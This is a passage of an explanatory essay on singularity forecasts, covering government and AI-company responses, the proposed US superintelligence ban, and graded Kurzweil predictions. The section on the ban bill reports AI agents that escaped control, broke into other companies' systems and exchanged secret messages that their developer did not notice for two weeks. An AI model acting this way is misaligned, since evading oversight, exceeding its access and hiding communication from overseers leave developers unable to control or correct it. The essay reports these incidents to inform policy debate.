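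The programme depends on whether the score can stand in for health. ARPA-H acknowledges that research on such scores is at an early stage and includes little data on adults under 60. Even when a measurement predicts illness in untreated people, changing it with a drug may not prevent the illness. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. ARPA-H's trials could show by the early 2030s whether any of the drugs improves the score, but researchers will have to follow the participants into the 2040s to learn whether a better score brought them more healthy years.

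## How governments and AI companies have treated the singularity

Legislators, science advisers and AI companies have had to deal with the idea of a singularity more directly than health officials, who could discuss exponential progress without taking a view on it. A few have adopted the forecast, others have set it aside as too remote to affect decisions, and many have prepared for the possibility without endorsing it. Some rely on a measured trend, some on expert warnings, and some on precaution, the principle that a sufficiently bad outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

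### Kurzweil before Congress

On 9 April 2003 Kurzweil testified before the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The committee was considering a bill to fund the field and wanted to know what harm the technology might do. Three years earlier Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

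In the House Committee on Science's transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil used the same trends as in his 2001 essay, especially the steady shrinking of machine parts, to predict that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He said people could then stay healthy indefinitely, and factories could make almost anything for pennies a pound. He also repeated his story about the biochemists who had doubted the Human Genome Project, but dated their doubts to 1985 instead of 1990.

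He also used the trends to argue that governments could not stop nanotechnology. It was advancing through hundreds of small, individually harmless steps in many fields, so giving it up would mean giving up nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce. He thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and make it more dangerous. He was encouraged by the example of computer viruses, which an unregulated industry had kept to the level of a nuisance.

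Langdon Winner, a political scientist, rejected the comparison with computer viruses because they stay inside computers, while new materials could enter people's bodies and the environment. He wanted researchers to test new materials in small, contained trials so that any harm would be reversible. Kurzweil had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that society would respond much more seriously to a deadly threat. Winner's argument was stronger, because a serious response does not help much if it comes after the damage is permanent.

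The chemist Vicki Colvin thought research money should go to studying how tiny particles affect health and the environment. She pointed out that self-replicating machines were not a technical goal of the federal nanotechnology programme. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to decide whether machines could build products molecule by molecule.

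Congress passed a version of the bill later that year as the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The act required officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human ability. This was a precaution, and Congress did not predict when such AI would arrive or ban any research. The act also required a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. In 2006 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do.

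### Converging technologies in America and Europe

American officials had already gone further in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report on a workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge. They thought this could directly connect brains and machines within about twenty years, and suggested that the century could end in world peace and universal prosperity. The forecast relied mostly on the opinions of enthusiastic experts. By 2010 Bainbridge was complaining about the lack of exponential results.

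The European Commission asked its own expert group to consider the same technologies. In *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004), written by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, the group agreed that the fields were converging but denied that the outcome was fixed. It wanted European societies to choose their goals and then direct research towards them. It also preferred "engineering for the mind", which gives people better tools and surroundings, to "engineering of the mind", which alters people themselves.

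Nordmann's group treated the future as something to decide, so it saw little need for a forecast. This approach works for research that governments fund, but governments have much less control over other countries and over private companies, which went on to develop the leading AI systems.

### A singularity after 2020

The US Congress came closest to adopting Kurzweil's forecast in a 2007 Joint Economic Committee study, *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think*. The study used Roco's four generations of nanotechnology and added the singularity as a possible fifth. Republican congressman Jim Saxton sponsored the study, and the economist Joseph Kennedy apparently wrote it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology*.

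| Period | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Passive nanostructures | Transparent sunscreen |
| 2005–2010 | Active nanostructures | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug |
| 2010–2015 | Systems of nanosystems | Networked devices that stop cancer cells from reproducing |
| 2015–2020 | Molecular nanosystems | Devices that roam the body and repair DNA |
| 2020 and beyond | The singularity | Machines that make discoveries too complex for humans |

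The last stage relied partly on the mistaken mathematical claim that the growth rate of every exponential curve eventually becomes almost infinite, which is true only of hyperbolic growth. The study also listed three assumptions behind the singularity: that competition would keep driving technology forward, that AI would speed up scientific discovery, and that technology could solve most current problems, including scarcity and ill health.

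The study did not promote belief in the singularity and predicted that daily life would change much more slowly than science. It noted that companies took more than a decade after replacing typewriters with computers to reorganise their supply chains around the internet. This caution was justified, since by 2020 no devices were travelling through the body and repairing DNA.

The committee also gave advice that was much less dramatic than its timetable. It supported more research into the health effects of nanoparticles, on which the federal programme claimed to spend about $35 million a year, and suggested giving the programme its own budget. Both ideas made sense whether or not a singularity was coming. The study's answer to Joy's fear of machines more intelligent than people was that the benefits of technology had always far outweighed its dangers. This argument also relies on a trend,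 which is weak evidence against a danger with no precedent.

### Why the White House set superintelligence aside

In October 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council called an intelligence explosion far from certain and perhaps impossible, and thought machine intelligence might just as plausibly keep rising gradually after passing the human level. It agreed with most experts in industry that general AI, able to match a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

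The council's main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research into long-term ones. This is a good argument if all the measures under consideration are useful in both cases, but it fails for a measure that is justified only if the fears are right, such as a halt to AI development. When general AI seemed decades away, officials could put off deciding on such a measure.

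The council did recommend watching for signs that general AI was getting closer. Researchers had suggested several milestones:

- A robot cleans a house as well as a person can.
- A single method does work that used to require several.
- A system applies what it has learned in one task to another, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry.

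Large language models have since passed the last two, but nobody has built a robot that can do everything a human cleaner does. The council also warned that progress would be harder to monitor if competition made AI laboratories more secretive. Anthropic's redaction of much of METR's evidence in 2026 shows how this can happen.

President Barack Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He said general AI was still a fairly long way off and that he had told his security advisers to worry more about nearer threats, but he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show it was approaching.

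The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought officials were playing the subject down. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) instead compared AI to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public. But they had also said that human-level general AI was very unlikely within twenty years, and they may simply have believed it. Progress since then has made that estimate look overconfident.

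### Warnings from AI developers and researchers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of leading AI companies. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" and called on governments to take the warnings seriously.

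Guterres relied on expert warnings and cited no trend. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as if its members agreed. Experts disagree about whether general AI would be dangerous and, more fundamentally, about whether AI will transform society at all. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge cannot settle that second question, because the answer also depends on beliefs about how history and technology develop. Hinton himself has attributed much of the disagreement about risk to temperament, saying he is "mildly depressed".

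This is a good reason not to treat the statement as a scientific finding. But a warning can justify an investigation even when experts disagree, particularly when some of the people giving it are building the technology. The UN's response was modest. Guterres set up an advisory body, which in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel on AI and regular talks between governments. The General Assembly created both in 2025.

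Governments also support the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts. In the February 2026 edition, the experts started from measured trends but considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lead to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprotected.

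Chinese official publications have begun to discuss the intelligence explosion too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post that month. Its publication shows that the party considers the danger fit for serious discussion, but does not commit the government to any policy.

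### The bill to ban superintelligence

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in March, would halt the building of new data centres and cites warnings from experts and industry leaders.

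Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, according to a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

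The summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The term also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much broader than that of I. J. Good, whose ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every human at every intellectual activity. The ban could cover a machine that is as capable as an ordinary office worker but unable to start an intelligence explosion.

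The sponsors of the proposed ban on superintelligence relied mainly on recent events and on what AI companies had admitted. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and broke into other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. These incidents are evidence that developers cannot reliably control their current systems, which is a reason for stricter safety rules even if AI never improves again. But they are weak evidence of how soon superintelligence might arrive.

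The bill also covers systems that might lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and outlaws any system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Sanders and Casar had said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the article concludes that their bill would ban AI already in use. By the sponsors' own description, that is correct, and it means the bill would do much more than guard against a distant possibility.

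Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. He called for such a ban the day after METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, so a measured trend seems to have influenced him in this case. The existing bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and a narrower one would have to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI to write code, which most AI developers now depend on.

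Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, shares many of the concerns behind the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone.

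### What AI companies have said and promised

AI companies have taken the possibility of superhuman machines seriously for longer than most politicians have. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treated general AI as unrealistic or as a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies were seriously trying to build it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, openly adopted the forecast in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the takeoff has started". But he also expected the most important parts of people's lives to be much the same in the 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with Vinge's idea of an end to the human era. He described very fast progress that people could adapt to as it came.

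Other company statements set conditions for slowing down but don't predict when those conditions will be met. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause the development of larger models or delay their release if its safeguards could not keep up. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025, and none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies are keeping these promises, because each company decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

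Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated, which the company counts as met if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold, in an amended version of the filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

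This is the clearest case of a major AI company applying a safety rule because of a forecast. Anthropic accepted that a recent trend was real and would continue for some time, but the threshold can be met without a runaway or a singularity. METR's estimate, published five days earlier, supports the judgement. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because US law punishes companies that mislead investors about risks, while a claim of accelerating progress may make the shares more attractive.

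### Whether to act on an uncertain forecast

People who favour early action argue that a forecast can matter even if it is unlikely to come true. For example, a safety measure that cost $10 billion and halved the risk of a $10 trillion disaster would be worth the money if the chance of the disaster were more than 0.2 per cent. The case is stronger when the harm would be permanent, as Winner argued in 2003, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

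Faster growth leaves less time between a warning and the event. Suppose a government plans to act when a dangerous ability reaches 1 per cent of the level that worries it. The ability must then double between six and seven times to reach that level. If it doubles every two years, the government has about thirteen years to respond. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for the length of tasks that AI can complete, the government has only two years, and passing a law and building a new agency can easily take that long. This is the best reason for a threshold like Anthropic's, which can take effect before anyone has observed the speed-up.

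Nobody can measure the probability on which such calculations depend. The $10 billion measure is an excellent investment if the probability is 2 per cent and a waste of money if it is 0.02 per cent. Researchers cannot reliably use trend lines or surveys to tell the two apart for an event that has never happened. The same reasoning can justify spending on almost any imaginable disaster, as long as the supposed losses are large enough.

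Nordmann's 2007 essay *If and Then* criticises writers who begin by asking what would happen if some technology became possible and end by treating the consequences as an urgent problem. It argues that imagined futures distract people from the technologies they already have. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) makes a similar case about superintelligence, noting that leaders have to judge claims about it in an environment that rewards hype. It recommends concentrating on problems that develop gradually from existing AI, so that governments do not neglect more certain harms or adopt risky policies.

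Acting on a forecast can also make the danger worse. Peterson told Congress in 2003 that if law-abiding countries delayed nanotechnology, others would take the lead. Opponents of a national AI ban can make the same argument today. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. A government that announces superintelligence is coming may therefore encourage its rivals to hurry. International agreements could reduce this pressure, but only if countries can check that others are complying.

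These objections are strongest against expensive measures that would be hard to undo. Monitoring AI research, requiring companies to report on it and drafting emergency powers in advance cost relatively little, and they remain useful if progress turns out to be gradual. A permanent ban would also forgo any benefits superintelligence might bring, including in medicine, so supporters of a ban need good evidence that superintelligence is feasible and that no safety rules could make it controllable. The incidents of 2026 do not establish the second point, because they show only that existing controls are inadequate.

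## Whether the forecasts count as science, and how they have fared

Some scientists and writers call the idea of a singularity a religion or a pseudoscience. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must rule out something people could observe, so that evidence can prove it wrong. Some of Kurzweil's claims fail this test, but he has also published hundreds of predictions with dates attached, and other people have checked them.

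### Why critics call it a religion

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, described the idea as one more attempt to escape death. Many believers expect to upload their minds into computers within a few decades, so others call the singularity the "rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven. Zorpette accepted that a machine could one day become conscious, but he thought people who were afraid of dying had settled on a timetable of about 25 years that greatly overestimated the speed of progress.

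The magazine had mostly looked for contributors who had not taken a public position, and its contributors disagreed. John Horgan concluded that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", as quoted in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* He found the longing behind it understandable but wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that machines would become conscious, but doubted that anyone then alive would be able to upload a mind. Vinge wrote the closing article.

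Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) called the singularity a myth that relied on wishful thinking. Nordmann also tried to explain why so few scientists challenged it. Large projects combine many disciplines, so physiologists and engineers have to take each other's claims on trust, and neither group has much reason to question an exciting promise that brings in money for both. This is plausible, but he gave no evidence of scientists who had kept quiet for that reason.

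The charge that believers choose dates early enough to save themselves is easier to test. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI made between 1950 and 2012, and found no sign that forecasters placed its arrival just before their own expected deaths. But more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The study should be read with some caution, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced another of its findings, that experts' predictions resemble those of non-experts, to a spreadsheet error. Even if forecasters hope to live forever, their predictions about computers can still be right.

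Kurzweil's language gives critics better grounds for the comparison with religion. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny", and he describes the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. He expects intelligence to spread from the Earth until it fills the universe. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and adds that different attitudes are common in Japan. A prediction with religious origins can still be true, but no observation could show that the universe lacks a purpose, so this part of Kurzweil's thinking is not science. Researchers can measure or extend a trend in the price of computing without it.

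The law of accelerating returns can be hard to refute too. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, limits it to information technologies. Some people had mocked exponential trends by noting that razors had gone from one blade to four and asking when the eight-blade razor would arrive. He replied that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. He also wrote that medicine had made only linear progress until it recently became an information technology. If a technology joins the category only when it starts to improve exponentially, no slowly improving technology can count against the law. Kurzweil could avoid this by naming the technologies and their rates in advance, as he has done for computing.

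He has responded in different ways to the charge that his forecasts are religious. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he said, "Not yet." In his 2005 book he acknowledged some apparent similarities with religion, but said he had reached his views through the practical problem of when to launch his inventions, since most inventions fail because they come too early or too late. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he began with faith, but his conclusions could still go further than his data.

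The science writer Carl Zimmer had expected to side with Horgan, who had already warned of an "apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". In *Brain Cuttings*, Zimmer (2011) describes going to a conference on the singularity, where he was tempted to reject everything he heard but decided not to. He then visited researchers developing the technologies that Kurzweil considers steps towards the singularity, and none of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously. Zimmer's visits were not a survey, but they suggest that scientists could work on these technologies without accepting Kurzweil's forecast.

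### Whether the subject deserved academic study

The computer scientist Amnon Eden thought such ridicule had prevented a proper debate. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complained that critics treated the whole subject as illegitimate instead of answering particular arguments. One American think tank had called the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for warning about AI.

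Eden and his colleagues had started studying the subject by 2009, and found that authors disagreed about what a singularity was, what would cause it and whether it would be an event or a period. They organised sessions at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. They then invited researchers with opposing views to write essays for a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, and asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to each. Opponents of the singularity idea wrote part of the book, and some argued that the idea was religious.

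Eden concluded from this work that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines accelerating change, a break in human history and intelligence far above the human level. This description is probably too narrow, because it excludes Sandberg's example of machines that overtake people while improving at a steady rate. Eden also distinguished a singularity of machines from one of enhanced humans. Most authors describe the machine singularity as a danger and the human one as a blessing, and he thought that confusing them had caused much of the dispute.

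He put films such as *The Terminator* in a different category. Researchers who worry about AI mostly fear machines that are indifferent to people, but critics often attack the film plot of machines that hate people. This complaint is fair, and it shows why critics need to say which claim they dispute. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepted in the same book that change is accelerating and that superhuman intelligence may emerge. He denied only that its arrival would matter more than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

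Eden reports that nobody at the conference sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI. This is weak evidence of agreement, because researchers who consider the subject worthless rarely travel to a conference about it. The book is better evidence that the subject can support academic work, because its authors had to answer critics in print.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". They divide each camp by how much certainty its members claim, and they trace the dispute mainly to beliefs about history.

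| Camp | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | A transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely but not certain (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the usual ones are wrong (Modis) |

In their view, the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to further innovation. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years, while Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang and looks ahead to 2045 and beyond. The two men could agree on everything a present-day AI system can do and still disagree about the future.

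This explains why new data rarely settle the argument. It also means that a strong transformationalist has a lot to prove, because anyone certain of the conclusion must be certain on all three questions. But Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that these questions may never be fully answered. People can measure whether research is getting harder, and a forecaster's record gives some idea of how far ahead that person can predict.

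### Grading the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010 he wrote that it contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct. Another 13 were "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. In October he counted 147 predictions in the same book and classed 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The correct and essentially correct predictions together make up 86 per cent of that total, a figure admirers still quote. Luu's *futurist predictions* gives Peter Diamandis as an example.

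Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find, so he organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) reports that he divided the text about 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They graded the statements in random order and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and the others graded at least ten each, making 531 judgements in total. Volunteers from the website Youtopia graded the predictions separately, but less rigorously, because nobody randomised the order.

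In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. Several people could grade the same statement, so the percentages for the volunteers are shares of all judgements.

| Predictions for | Graded by | Statements | True or mostly true | Partial or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
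| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Outside graders thus gave Kurzweil at most half the score he gave himself, and he did worse over twenty years than over ten. Armstrong still called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Many of Kurzweil's predictions were specific, and a random guess about life ten years ahead would almost always be wrong. A proper comparison would need other people's forecasts from 1999, graded in the same way.

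Some correct predictions were also easy. The volunteers gave their best mark for 2019 to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue. All of them rejected five statements, mostly about lifelike virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch. Kurzweil had also expected most meetings and lessons to take place remotely by 2019. Many people did meet and study remotely in 2020, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

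Some readers of the results suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but ten years too early, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. Others thought that change takes twice as long as he expects, which would move the date to 2039. His score will probably rise in either case, because a technology that has become common usually stays common.

### How wording changes the score

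Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", connected in a network. He graded this as essentially correct, imagining somebody at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer. He added that many such devices contain more than one computer and that multicore processors would soon take the total past a dozen. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, asked how many people really carried a dozen computers and how many of the devices were connected to each other. The prediction can be graded as nearly true if the count includes chips and the devices on the desk, but it is false if only what an ordinary person would call a computer counts.

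The same choice affects other predictions. Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard and that people would commonly wear computers in clothing and jewellery. Both predictions are much easier to defend if a music player in a shirt pocket counts as a computer. One generous definition can therefore make several failed predictions count as successes, so the 147 predictions are not independent tests.

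The number of predictions also depends on the grader. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of one out of two. The sentence would have scored zero if it had been treated as a single prediction. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, gave Kurzweil a score of 10 to 20 per cent, whereas Armstrong had given him about half.

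Graders also have to decide how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. When a quantity grows quickly, a forecast can be far too high for its target year and still be only a few years early. Kurzweil expected the fastest supercomputer of 2009 to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second. The fastest machine at the end of that year ran at about 1.8 petaflops, less than a tenth of the speed he predicted, but IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia began work in 2012, only three years late.

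Kurzweil argues that being a few years off hardly matters, because his critics expected such things to take decades or to remain impossible. That is a reasonable way to compare his view of the future with theirs, but he made forecasts in order to time inventions, and for that purpose a few years matter. Rennie pointed out that a company that had relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or instant speech translation could have been in trouble. Rennie also thought that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". A milder criticism seems fairer, because the outside volunteers who graded the predictions could reach a verdict in nearly nine cases out of ten.

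### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. In 2002 Kurzweil bet $20,000 on this prediction with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Their rules require three judges to interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the volunteers.

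The date now looks reasonable, though many experts considered it absurd. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five-minute conversations. Two hours with a determined expert is a much harder test. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* (2024), Kurzweil thinks that machines now know too much to pass easily as human and have to hide some of their abilities.

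He usually means something broader by human-level AI. In a 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, he said that by 2029 machines would match the most skilled people in most fields, though a few abilities, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take several years longer. Because of that exception, people could argue over this prediction as they did over his predictions for 2009.

AI has already helped to prove a conjecture that the most skilled mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according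 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of ordinary work. It gives AI systems freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent.

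That is more than a sixteenfold increase in about a year, though a percentage cannot keep growing at that rate. The system still did worse than the professional on nearly three in five projects. A score somewhat above 50 per cent, rather than 100, would put a machine level with the professionals on this kind of work, because two equally good freelancers doing the same projects would each match or beat the other at least half the time.

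To fulfil Kurzweil's broader forecast, AI systems would need the same ability in most other fields. They would have to complete projects that take people weeks or months, and do well at tasks whose results are hard to check, where METR found them much weaker. If human level includes physical work, robots would also have to do the work of a cleaner or an electrician in an unfamiliar building. With three years left, it seems likely that a machine will be able to win the bet, and possible that one will match skilled people in most fields.

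Human-level AI by 2029 would not confirm all of Kurzweil's reasoning. He expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain, but current systems came mostly from training on text and on tasks with checkable answers. His emphasis on growing computing power has held up much better. The forecast for 2045 would need separate evidence, because it concerns what happens after machines reach human level.

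### How the sceptics have fared

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, and some of their claims are as hard to test as Kurzweil's. Zorpette doubted that a machine would become conscious within 25 years, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI, uploaded minds and eternal life might arrive within a century, but thought them less likely than enthusiasts believed. His position is sensible, but almost any outcome would fit it.

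The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made riskier predictions in *Alchemy and AI* (1965). He predicted that AI researchers' optimism would fade as they ran into difficulties with language and context, and he was right for decades. He also suggested that digital computers might be close to their limit and that nobody could make direct progress towards building intelligent ones. Later computers proved him wrong about that.

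In 2008, Nordmann wrote that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated". This was already false for deaths in the United States, where the age-adjusted cancer death rate had been falling since the early 1990s and the stroke death rate had dropped by about a third in ten years.

He also ridiculed a forecast that devices connecting the brain to a computer would be as fast as speech by 2020. Enthusiasts based it on the rise in how much users could send, from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. Nordmann thought a more natural connection would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.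 The enthusiasts' date was too early, but Nordmann was too pessimistic, because the system learned to recognise her attempts to speak without any general theory of thought.

Modis's forecast for internet use was about twenty points too low, but he at least gave a number. Brooks did too, and set a good example for both sides. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his yearly reviews of them.

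One of Brooks's predictions was that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. By 2024, Waymo was offering the public driverless rides around San Francisco with a very wide choice of stops. If that counts as arbitrary, Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic. A defender could reply that the cars sometimes stop a short walk from the chosen address. Anyone who accepts that defence should judge Kurzweil's prediction about a dozen computers just as generously.

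## What panels and surveys of experts show

Panels and surveys since 2008 have found much more disagreement among experts than Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) suggests. Its introduction describes a "widespread belief" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists that self-improving AI will take off rapidly. Commentators often rely on such impressions. Kurzweil, Modis and Brooks are also a poor guide to what researchers in general expect, because they are individuals who chose to publish forecasts.

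### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

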